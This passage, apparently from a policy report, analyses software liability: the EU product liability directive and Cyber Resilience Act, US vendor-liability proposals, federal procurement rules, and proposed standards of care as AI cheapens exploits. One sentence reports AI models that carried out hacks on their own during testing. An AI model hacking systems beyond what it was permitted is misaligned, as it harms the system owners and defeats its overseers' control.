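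### Who can sue, and whom

Under Article 5, only a natural person, not a company, can claim compensation. Heirs can take over the claim, and so can an insurer that has paid the victim.

The victim can sue the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component (Article 8). If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU are liable too. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. A shop is liable if the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace whose presentation would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplies the product.

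This partly closes the gap the CRA leaves for foreign sellers, since some app stores may be liable for programs whose makers have nobody in Europe. Someone who downloads a program directly from a foreign vendor's website may still have nobody to collect compensation from.

### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7). Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, any recall, and the needs of the intended users. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a firewall is, they must also consider any failure to do so.

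A vulnerability can make a product defective (recital 32), but not every vulnerability will. Nearly all software has vulnerabilities, and a court might decide that people expect a browser to contain flaws and its maker to fix them quickly. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove a defect. Releasing a fix does not by itself show that the previous version was defective (Article 7(3)). This rule is sensible, because vendors might otherwise hesitate to publish fixes.

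Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect was caused by software, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control as long as it is able to supply updates (Article 4(5)). The directive does not require manufacturers to issue updates (recital 51), but a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a dangerous flaw that it could have fixed and did not.

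Under this wording, liability could outlast the vendor's support period, because a company that has stopped updating a router may still be able to update it. The company could then reduce its exposure by dismantling its update system, which would leave owners worse off. The CRA's minimum support period limits that incentive from December 2027. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, objected that the government's bill went further than the directive on control. It wanted manufacturers to lose the defence only if the cause itself, such as the missing update, was within their control.

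Manufacturers also have a "development-risk defence" (Article 11(1)(e)). They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone while the manufacturer controlled the product, not what the company itself knew (recital 52). AI should therefore narrow the defence. A vendor might once have argued that nobody could have found a 20-year-old bug in heavily tested code, like the one Mozilla fixed in April 2026, but it can hardly argue that if an AI model it could have used would have found the bug.

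Member states that already deny manufacturers this defence may continue to do so. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, nine states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had chosen by June 2026 to keep the defence, sometimes with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft did not include it.

### Getting the evidence

The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them (Article 10). Most of the proof is in the manufacturer's files, so Article 9 requires a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. A manufacturer that needs evidence from the victim, such as a record of which updates were installed, can ask for it on similar terms.

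Courts must also presume some facts in the victim's favour, though the manufacturer can rebut every presumption:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product is defective |
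| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

Once the CRA's main requirements apply, breaches of safety rules could become the usual basis for presuming that software is defective. A victim who shows that a manufacturer ignored the duty to fix flaws without delay would have a strong argument for that presumption. Victims can also request the risk assessments and test reports that the CRA makes manufacturers keep. Customers of a browser-based service outside the CRA cannot rely on the same rules.

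The files may also contain flaws that the vendor found, rated and decided not to fix. As Sistany observes, the directive can address such a decision only through a lawsuit after the harm has occurred.

Businesses worry most about how courts will apply these presumptions. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The concern is reasonable, because the directive leaves national courts to decide case by case when proof is excessively difficult. But a single test would be hard to write, and the presumptions that depend on missing evidence or a broken safety rule are much more predictable.

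A victim has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable (Article 16). A manufacturer's warning to users about an attack could help start that period. All claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear (Article 17). Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years. Unlike the American time limit for small aircraft, the EU limit can therefore end claims over a product that the manufacturer still updates every week.

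### Hackers and missed updates

Under Article 13(1) of the directive, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the exploitation of a vulnerability as its example. The victim can therefore recover the full loss from the manufacturer, even though the hacker caused it deliberately. American vendors, by contrast, can argue that they owe users no protection from a stranger's crime. The EU rule still requires a defect, so an owner who gives a password to a fraudster may have no claim.

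Under Article 13(2), a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the victim's own fault, for example if the victim negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a fix and the owner ignores it for a year. The manufacturer is not liable for failing to supply an update (recital 51), but the product still had the flaw when it was sold. The owner might therefore claim for the original defect and lose some or all of the compensation for ignoring the fix.

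A user who installs fixes within a reasonable time can recover the full loss but otherwise may recover nothing, so both the user and the vendor have a strong reason to act. This is better than dividing every loss by a fixed percentage, which left both sides with too little reason to take care in Helland and Tabarrok's model of aircraft accidents. However, a reasonable time is hard to define now that an exploit can follow a fix within hours, and the directive gives no number of days. Vendors can avoid most of these disputes by installing updates automatically.

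Article 15 forbids contracts and national laws from excluding or limiting liability to the victim, including through financial caps, so a cap like the one in the dental practice's American licence has no effect on a claim under the directive. Victims also no longer bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post).

Unlimited liability could discourage firms from supplying software components, and Article 12(2) offers small suppliers some relief. A small firm whose software goes into another company's product can get that company to agree not to reclaim compensation from it. The agreement doesn't bind victims, who can still sue the small firm directly.

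### A wiped family archive and a €50m business loss

Suppose a family buys an internet-connected storage device for its photographs in January 2028. The following year, criminals hijack it through a flaw the manufacturer has known about for three months. They delete the photographs and damage a laptop on the same network beyond repair. A specialist charges €600 to recover the photographs, and the laptop was worth €900.

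Article 6 covers death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The family can therefore claim €1,500, but not the price of the storage device, because damage to the defective product itself does not count. Its lawyer asks the court to order disclosure of the manufacturer's bug reports, which show the three-month delay. The delay supports a presumption that the device was defective. Because this kind of flaw typically leads to lost files, the court can also presume that the defect caused the loss. Neither the criminals' part in the attack nor the licence terms reduce the award.

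If the family had a free backup, it could not claim for the lost data (recital 20). Any files that a parent also used for work would not count. If the criminals had copied and published the photographs instead of deleting them, the family could claim under the directive only if the publication caused a medically recognised psychological injury. For the loss of privacy itself, it would have to rely on data-protection law. The directive would therefore have done little for the people whose data was copied in the MOVEit attack.

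Now suppose that criminals exploit a flaw in a logistics company's warehouse software and shut the company down for a month, costing it €50m in business. The company cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. An individual who owned the business directly could not claim for the lost business either, because purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability (recital 24). The directive also excludes damage to data used for work. If the attack caused a forklift to injure a warehouse worker, the worker could claim for the injury and the resulting loss of wages. The company would still have to rely on its contract and national law, and the directive's ban on liability caps would not apply to its claim.

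Legislators set these limits because the directive is meant to protect individuals. They also wanted to avoid too many lawsuits over professional data (recital 22). The limits apply to small businesses as well as large ones, so the directive doesn't cover a dental practice's lost appointments or patient records.

This greatly weakens the vendor's incentive to take care. In the two-vendor example, strict liability made care worthwhile once the vendor bore about 27% of the harm. If the product serves mainly businesses, the directive would cover perhaps 10% of the harm. Even if every eligible victim recovered in full, the careless vendor would expect to pay €1m a year and the careful one €2.25m, including the cost of care. Carelessness would still be cheaper even with the CRA fines, which lowered the threshold to about 17%.

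Biczók and colleagues rightly put the EU at the forefront of treating software as a product, but the directive doesn't settle software liability as a whole. It covers injured people, damaged belongings and lost private files, so makers of home devices and medical software now face a serious risk of liability. Makers of business software, whose failures mostly cause financial losses, face little risk unless contract or national law makes them pay.

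### Collective actions

Even people with valid claims may not pursue them. Suppose the hijacking cost 50,000 families €600 each, or €30m in total. If only one family in fifty went to court, the manufacturer would pay €0.6m, which is 2% of the harm.

Collective actions could raise that share. The directive lets someone sue on behalf of several victims where EU or national law allows it (Article 5(2)). It also leaves in place the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, under which designated bodies such as consumer associations can sue for groups of consumers (recital 29). The procedural details still depend heavily on the country.

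Software suits this kind of case unusually well because copies of the same version are identical. Once a court has found one item defective, it can treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one (recital 30), so a single finding could cover all 50,000 families. The families' circumstances would still differ, since some would have had backups and others would have ignored an update. If the group did win €30m, a small manufacturer might go bankrupt, and the directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation funds for such cases (Article 8(5)).

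### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect only through national laws, according to the law firm Covington (2025), and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. At least four of the 27 had passed theirs by early December 2026. Hungary was first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition*. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In September, Reed Smith counted another eleven countries with drafts, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, and some of them may have passed their laws since.

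Austria is among the other countries running late. Its justice ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, and parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. An Austrian who buys a defective program in January may therefore be unsure which rules apply, although the draft is meant to cover products supplied after 8 December.

Germany chose to write a new Product Liability Act, set out in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The industry federation BDI opposed much of what the directive required. According to the Lobbyregister (2026), parliament's lobbying register, it argued that the changes would upset a balanced system to industry's disadvantage and invite abusive lawsuits, and asked for better protection of trade secrets. Germany could concede little, because Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more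 lenient than the directive's unless the directive itself allows them.

It does let compensation for non-material losses, such as the distress of losing family photographs, vary with national law (Article 6(2)). Inside Privacy reports that Germany's draft applied its general civil-law principles to such losses. The Dutch draft did not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, although the directive does. The family in the example could receive different amounts in Berlin and Amsterdam.

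Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The directive does not bind the rest of the UK, so a vendor could face different claims over the same program in Belfast and London.

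## Shifting responsibility to vendors in the United States

An American vendor that sells in Europe must already report attacks on its products there, and it will soon face claims if its software injures people or destroys their private files. No general federal law in the United States imposes either duty. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making vendors liable for insecure software. Congress did not act on the proposal, but the administration used federal purchasing to put pressure on vendors. The Trump administration has since removed much of that pressure.

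### What the 2023 strategy proposed

In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the White House argued that market forces often reward vendors that rush out vulnerable products. It called for a law that would stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract, set a standard of care, and create a safe harbour for those that develop and maintain their software securely. In *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (2023), the lawyer Jim Dempsey interprets these provisions together as a call for reasonable rather than perfect security.

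Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* reprints the key paragraph, which is narrower than most summaries of it. The limit on disclaimers would apply only to companies "with market power" and would stop them only from "fully disclaiming liability". The higher standards of care would cover "specific high-risk scenarios".

Those qualifications could leave the dental practice no better off. The maker of its booking program probably has no market power. Even if it did, a cap of one year's fees is not a full disclaimer, so the practice might still recover only $6,000 of its $200,000 loss. A law meant to give vendors a financial reason to take care would also have to address low caps, for example by setting a minimum share of the loss that customers could recover regardless of the contract.

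Confining the rule to powerful vendors made more sense before cheap exploits, when attackers mostly ignored the little-known programs that smaller vendors make.

Dempsey defends the proposal as an extension of an old principle to software. Early car makers argued that they had no contract with the driver and had not made the faulty part. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, rejected both arguments and held Buick responsible for a faulty wheel from another firm, because Buick could have tested it. He also held that the duty to inspect grows as danger becomes more probable. On that reasoning, a vendor should look harder for flaws now that a model can exploit them for a few thousand dollars. The precedent has limits, though, because Buick's customer suffered a physical injury and no criminal had tampered with the wheel, while most software victims lose money to a hacker.

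### Why no bill followed

Before the strategy, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and outside experts, had recommended vendor liability. According to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, the government has adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not the one on vendor liability.

The Record's interviews, from near the end of Biden's term, suggest that the biggest obstacle was designing the liability rules. Some people wanted juries to decide whether a program was safe enough, as they do for other products. Others would have protected from liability any vendor that qualified under an existing government scheme. The Solarium Commission proposed a safe harbour for vendors that patched known vulnerabilities, which Dempsey considered incomplete because reasonable coding would also have prevented many undiscovered flaws. Another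 plan would have set a deadline for vendors to adopt practices that eliminate whole categories of flaw, and made any vendor that missed it liable.

The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces decades of argument over unsettled questions such as which harms should lead to liability, how to treat open-source code, and whether a regulator or the courts should develop the rules.

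The Biden administration ended before the White House chose an approach to software liability. The White House cyber office met legal experts in April 2024 and software companies a few weeks later. The experts urged it to rely on private lawsuits, while officials were considering a more regulatory approach, at least for the standard of care. The office expected to keep collecting views until the end of March 2025, more than two months after Biden left office.

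Supporters of liability also blame the industry's influence. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham who attended the April meeting, worried that officials were consulting vendors so much that the result would favour the vendors. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the White House too often deferred to industry. They may be right, but much of the explanation is simply that Congress had no text to vote on.

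### Using the government's purchases instead

The government can set conditions on what it buys without asking Congress for a liability law. In 2020 hackers slipped malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define secure development practices and agencies to buy software from vendors that followed them.

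The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, turned the order into a paperwork requirement in 2022. Its memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a signed statement from the software's producer, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The cybersecurity agency CISA wrote a common form for these statements. A company that signed it confirmed, among other things, that it built the software in a secure environment, tracked where its components came from, and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities.

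The form gave vendors a reason to take care, but only in proportion to their federal sales, so a company that sells only to dentists had no reason to change anything. In the two-vendor example, care costs €2m a year. If the government had a one-in-five chance each year of catching a false statement, and then stopped buying for a year, the vendor would need more than €10m in annual profit from federal sales for care to pay for itself. The risk of prosecution for a false statement would lower that figure. Private customers of the same product would also benefit from that care, since vendors rarely write separate code for the government.

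The form also relied on vendors' own statements. Biden tried to fix this with an executive order on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. It called for procurement rules that would require vendors to send CISA evidence for their statements, which CISA would check.

CISA's Secure by Design pledge required even less. It began in May 2024, when 68 companies promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as reducing default passwords, making a common type of flaw rarer and getting customers to install fixes faster. Companies that failed faced no penalty. The goals were sensible, and customers can hold a vendor to a public promise. But a voluntary pledge mainly attracts vendors that care about their reputation, so it puts little pressure on careless ones.

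### What the Trump administration withdrew and kept

President Trump cancelled the plan for procurement rules in June 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the signed statements altogether. Trump's order kept NIST's work on secure development, and ML Strategies, a consultancy, notes that it also promoted AI as a way to find vulnerabilities quickly.

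On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, then made the statements themselves optional and told agencies to set their own requirements (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), the official reasons were that the old policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements that suited them and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

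| Measure | Where it came from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signed statement | OMB memorandum, 2022 | Agencies may ask for it |
| Procurement rules requiring statements, with checks by CISA | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump cancelled the plan in June 2025 |
| Lists of a product's components | OMB memorandum, 2022 | Agencies may ask for them |
| Agencies' inventories of their software | OMB memorandum, 2022 | Agencies must still keep them |
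| NIST's secure development guidance | Biden's order, 2021 | Trump's June 2025 order told NIST to update it |
| Security rules for telecom carriers | Federal Communications Commission, January 2025 | The commission repealed them in November 2025 |

Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) points out that agencies must also write their own policies for checking software and hardware, so the government still asks about security. Tailored questions could work better than the common form, because a signature on that form told an agency little about a particular product, and a nuclear laboratory ought to ask for more than a museum.

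The drawback is that each agency now negotiates with vendors on its own. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for sellers. Careful vendors have lost a cheap, standard way to distinguish themselves from careless ones, and small agencies may lack the staff to devise anything better.

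Vought's memorandum also moves responsibility back toward customers, whereas the 2023 strategy aimed to take that burden off them. It acknowledges that agencies depend on producers to make secure products, but it makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the software on the agency's network. The administration's own cyber strategy, published in March 2026, promised companies lighter regulation and did not revive the plan for vendor liability.

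Congress has shown some interest in conditions on federal purchasing. A 2025 bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, would require federal contractors to adopt policies for receiving vulnerability reports, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025). That would help outside researchers get flaws fixed, but it would not compensate anyone when a vendor ignored a report.

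### The Warner–Cruz telecom bill

In September 2026 Warner and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a telecom security bill. It followed Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that got into at least nine large American telecom companies. Earlier rules, now repealed, would have required carriers to secure their networks and certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risk.

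The *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a working group of officials and industry members to write voluntary best practices. Independent assessors could then certify companies that follow them. The group would have 18 months to write the practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

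The bill covers carriers and any supplier for which the group writes practices. The group would have seats for equipment makers and for providers of cloud services, network management and security software, so some software vendors could qualify.

Cruz argues that voluntary practices can keep up with changing threats, while "rigid federal mandates" soon go out of date. Warner calls the bill a good start and says that carriers that adopt best practices will have more resilient networks. Ten months earlier, in his office's *Warner Responds to FCC Rollback of Salt Typhoon Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), he had criticised the FCC for giving up "meaningful, enforceable" standards. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that Warner and other Democrats also warned at the time that voluntary codes without penalties would let the hacking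 continue. Warner's support for a voluntary scheme probably reflects what a Republican Senate would pass more than a change of mind.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that the bill would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to take action against them. In EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, its director, Alan Butler, says this is especially dangerous now because AI systems have caused an alarming rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities over the past six months. In the reasons quoted by CyberScoop and The Record, Warner and Cruz discuss the voluntary practices and do not mention liability.

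A reasonable argument for such a trade is that companies may not adopt voluntary practices unless they get something in return, and protection from lawsuits costs the government no money. But the 2023 strategy would have combined its safe harbour with new liability for vendors, whereas this bill, if EPIC is right, would protect companies that had accepted no new liability.

The limit on state enforcement could matter more than the limit on private claims. Contracts and the economic loss rule already restrict private claims, while state attorneys general are among the few who still win money from software vendors after a breach.

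The bill's prospects are poor. Republicans on the Commerce Committee voted for it in November, but Democrats, who take the majority in January, boycotted the meeting, according to *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Protection for sharing threat data

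The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats with the government and with each other. A stopgap measure keeps this protection in force only until 11 December 2026. In early November, banks, utilities and other industries urged Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The telecom industry also wants a long-term renewal (USTelecom, *Effective Cybersecurity Requires “a Whole-of-Society” Approach*).

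This protection is compatible with making vendors liable, because the act protects a vendor that warns others about an attack but gives no defence to a claim over the flaw that let the attackers in. Faster exploits strengthen the case for renewal, since a company that waits for its lawyers to approve a warning may send it too late to help. The American law only removes one reason for keeping quiet, whereas the EU requires manufacturers to report within 24 hours.

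### How cheap exploits change the argument

Recent attention in Congress has gone mostly to AI companies. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that House Democrats plan new rules for AI companies whose models carried out hacks on their own during testing, while Republicans complain that the government does not enforce existing laws. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Neither the planned rules nor the bill would change the liability of vendors whose software flaws the AI exploited.

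Supporters of vendor liability want the cost to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Bruce Schneier writes in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he has argued for this since at least 2003. The opposing arguments are nearly as old, and cheaper exploits affect them in different ways.

Software companies say that the market already punishes insecure vendors and that customers can negotiate better terms. Herr replies that some makers of VPNs, the programs staff use to connect to an office network from outside, are enough to disprove this. Cheap exploits strengthen the industry's argument where products are well known, because more frequent attacks make a reputation for carelessness more damaging. But they don't help a dental practice judge a little-known program or negotiate its terms.

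Attackers now break in most often by exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Verizon's latest figures. This weakens another argument opponents make, that phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files, is a bigger problem than flawed code. Vendors still have a partial defence, because many victims of exploited vulnerabilities had not installed an available fix.

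AI makes attacks easier, which weakens the software industry's argument that it is unfair to blame vendors for crimes. When an attack took a specialist several weeks, it could look like bad luck to the maker of a minor program. When a model can do the same work overnight, the maker should expect somebody to try it. The argument still has weight where even a careful vendor would have failed to stop an attack, as Mozilla did against Epoch AI's attacks, and it favours liability for negligence over strict liability.

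Fear of litigation is harder to dismiss. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said in SC Media's *Software liability* that people could exploit an ambiguous law for money and that such a law would hurt good and bad companies alike. Techdirt adds that plaintiffs and courts would each interpret the duty differently, whereas a regulator would apply one set of criteria. A safe harbour would help little if a company had to go through an expensive lawsuit to prove it qualified.

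Cheap exploits strengthen these objections. More attacks will produce more possible claims, and plaintiffs' lawyers can find flaws with the same models that criminals use. If courts took a long list of bugs as evidence of carelessness, Mozilla, which fixed 423 in a month, would look worse than a vendor that had not looked for any. Pugh would prefer a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised standards, and helped draft a New Jersey bill that offered one without a right to sue. Such a law would protect careful companies, but it would not threaten careless ones unless people could sue or a regulator was active.

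AI-written exploits also support Cruz's and Techdirt's warning that legal requirements go out of date. A 30-day deadline for releasing a fix might have looked strict in 2020, but it would now leave users exposed for weeks after a model could have written the attack. Rules that name particular methods or deadlines are the most likely to become outdated. The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable flaws avoids that problem, but it leaves vendors less certain about what the law requires.

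The effect on small vendors is the most difficult problem. Henry Young of BSA, the software industry's trade group, says that thinking about liability takes time from more valuable work. The lost time matters more when engineers already have more reported bugs than they can check. Techdirt expects large companies to cope and small ones to give up, which would leave customers with fewer choices. The security expert Adam Shostack, on the blog Shostack + Friends, also expects a big shift with undesirable consequences. But small vendors make many of the programs that cheap exploits have put at risk, so exempting them would leave their customers without a remedy.

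Open-source volunteers are easier to accommodate. Techdirt warns that they would stop contributing if they could be held liable, but an American law could exempt them, as the European laws do.

Techdirt argues that writing code involves expressive choices, so the First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts the government's power to dictate how people write it. This objection does not depend on the price of an attack. The judge in the Character.AI case dealt with a similar problem by separating the app's design from the ideas it expressed. That distinction would probably make a law requiring vendors to pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented easier to defend than one prescribing how to write the code.

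## Setting the standard of care and the safe harbour

A law that makes vendors pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented has to define reasonable care. American courts have had a formula for this since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so for software *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

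In the two-vendor example, care costs €2m a year and a mass attack causes €50m of harm. Skipping care is negligent if care would have lowered the yearly chance of an attack by more than four percentage points (2 ÷ 50). Before exploits became cheap, care lowered it by one point and avoided an expected €0.5m of harm a year, so the careless vendor was acting reasonably. Now that exploits are cheap, care lowers it by 15 points and avoids €7.5m, so the same omission is negligent even though the law has not changed.

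The test also limits what a vendor owes. If spending a further €3m a year would cut the chance from 5% to 2%, it would avoid only €1.5m of harm, so a vendor that declines to spend it isn't negligent, and a customer whom criminals then hack has no claim. A court has to assess the precautions one at a time, because together they cost €5m and avoid €9m of harm, which would make the further €3m look justified.

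In practice nobody knows these probabilities. The victim's expert would estimate how much less likely the attack would have been if the vendor had tested more, and the vendor's expert would give a lower estimate. Courts also judge care by what the defendant could have foreseen when it acted. A vendor that skipped a check in 2023 has a better excuse than one that skips it now, after Anthropic's study in June and Epoch AI's in October. For code released around the middle of this year, lawyers could argue about whether the risk was already obvious.

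A rule that tells vendors only to act reasonably leaves the court to decide what that requires. In *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (2024), the law professors Bambauer and Teplinsky like the rule's flexibility, since one sentence can cover both a start-up and Microsoft. But some vendors would overspend to be safe, and others would do too little and hope for a lenient court. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest giving judges a list of factors to weigh, as US copyright law does for fair use. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would ask instead whether the vendor should have chosen a safer design, which spares the victim from proving how the vendor behaved. That approach isn't cheap either, because it requires evidence about the alternatives and what they would have cost.

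### Banning the well-known mistakes

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Jim Dempsey seeks more certainty than either approach gives. He proposes a fixed minimum for the finished product and a safe harbour for vendors that develop software carefully. The minimum, which he calls the floor, is a list of flaws that no product should contain. If an attacker exploits one of them and causes harm, the vendor would be liable more or less automatically.

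In the interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey explains that the list would come from data on real attacks. CISA publishes the flaws that attackers exploit most often. The MITRE Corporation, a research body funded by the US government, catalogues the coding mistakes behind such flaws, and had identified 934 of them when Dempsey was writing. About 25,000 new vulnerabilities were then appearing each year, but they kept coming from the same mistakes. Dempsey thinks that nearly half of the mistakes on MITRE's yearly list of the worst have been there every year since it began in 2019. This persistence is a good answer to the complaint that legal requirements go out of date, at least for this part of the rule.

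For flaws not on the banned list, Dempsey borrows the design-defect test from product liability. A vendor would be liable if it passed over a safer design that cost little more and the result was unreasonably dangerous. It could escape liability for these flaws by showing that it had followed a set of sound development practices, but this defence would not cover flaws on the banned list.

Victims would enforce the rule through private lawsuits, mostly between businesses, and Congress would have to stop vendors from disclaiming liability in their licences. Nobody could sue over a flaw that had caused no damage. Dempsey added that condition because he feared people would make a business of searching software for flaws, suing and demanding money. The condition matters more now that AI models can do the searching.

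Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, supports the plan, which he describes as sorting flaws into easy ones that a vendor should have caught, hard ones that it couldn't reasonably have caught, and those in the middle. He notes that courts already decide such cases in other fields. For example, restaurants can't remove every risk of food poisoning, but they are still liable for some of it.

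The list's weak point is the boundary between easy and hard flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Software* quotes Jeff Williams, an application security specialist, who objects that every type of flaw ranges from completely obvious to "insanely complex". He is right about many entries on the list, but not all. A program either has a default password or doesn't, so a court can apply that ban in minutes. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside, which can let an attacker insert code. It may be a beginner's error or may depend on a rare sequence of events in millions of lines of code. If the ban covered every overflow, even a browser maker with a large security team would be strictly liable for many of its bugs. The list should therefore name only mistakes that need no judgement to identify, or include others only where a stated test would have found them.

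AI also moves flaws from the hard group to the easy group, so a boundary drawn in 2024 would already be out of date. It narrows the development-risk defence in the EU in the same way.

### Automatic liability and automatic immunity

*Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) adds two fixed rules to the ordinary duty of reasonable care. A vendor that engages in a listed worst practice is automatically liable (the "sword"), and a vendor that follows a listed best practice is immune (the "shield"). The general duty still covers everything the lists leave out.

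Their immunity applies issue by issue. Suppose the maker of the dental booking program encrypts patient records to the required strength but fails to check what users type into its forms. Patients could not sue the maker over the encryption, but they could sue if attackers got in through the forms. This is stricter than Dempsey's safe harbour, under which good practice would protect a vendor from claims over any hard-to-detect flaw above the floor.

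| | Dempsey | Bambauer and Teplinsky |
|---|---|---|
| What brings automatic liability | Default passwords; overflows; path traversal, where an attacker uses directory names to reach files that should be off limits | A built-in administrator account whose password nobody can change; other practices that experts agree are dangerous |
| What earns protection | Feeding the program random inputs; running tools that inspect the code; recording which outside components it contains | A channel for bug reports and records of the response; strong encryption; checks on inputs; programming languages that prevent memory errors |
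| What decides the remaining cases | Whether a safer design was available at little extra cost | Whether the vendor took reasonable care |
| Who keeps the lists | CISA, after public comment | CISA, with yearly updates and emergency additions to the worst practices |

Bambauer and Teplinsky also deal with old code, since much insecure software is old. The shield would protect code of any age as soon as it complied. The sword would apply only after three years, about half the average life of a program, and CISA could grant up to two more in cases of hardship. Their example is the software in American cash machines, much of it written in COBOL, a language that few programmers still know. During the delay, the government would also subsidise compliance, since vendors bear the cost of better security and the public gets much of the benefit.

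A three-year delay is long when a model can write an exploit overnight, and customers would bear the risk throughout. The delay is also harder to justify now that AI can help rewrite old programs. A shorter period for flaws that a vendor can remove with a small update, such as a hard-coded password, would cost little and protect people sooner.

Both designs should also reduce the mistakes that can erase negligence's advantage over strict liability, because a court can apply a ban just by looking at the product.

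### Judging the code or the way the vendor wrote it

Dempsey's floor applies to the product and his safe harbour to the development process. Product tests are cheaper to apply after an attack, because an expert can examine a copy of the program without reading the vendor's emails. They also give developers a clear target, but they can't cover flaws that nobody has described, and a vendor might fix only the listed ones.

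Process tests cover all of development but are much easier to game. The leading American example is the Secure Software Development Framework, which NIST published in 2022. Developers who follow it identify their risks, choose security requirements to match and document what they did. In the interview with Pell, Dempsey points out that a company can justify weak protection by playing down its risks. Developers also decide for themselves which tools to use and how to set them up, then use them that way, so a careless vendor could comply with nearly all of the framework.

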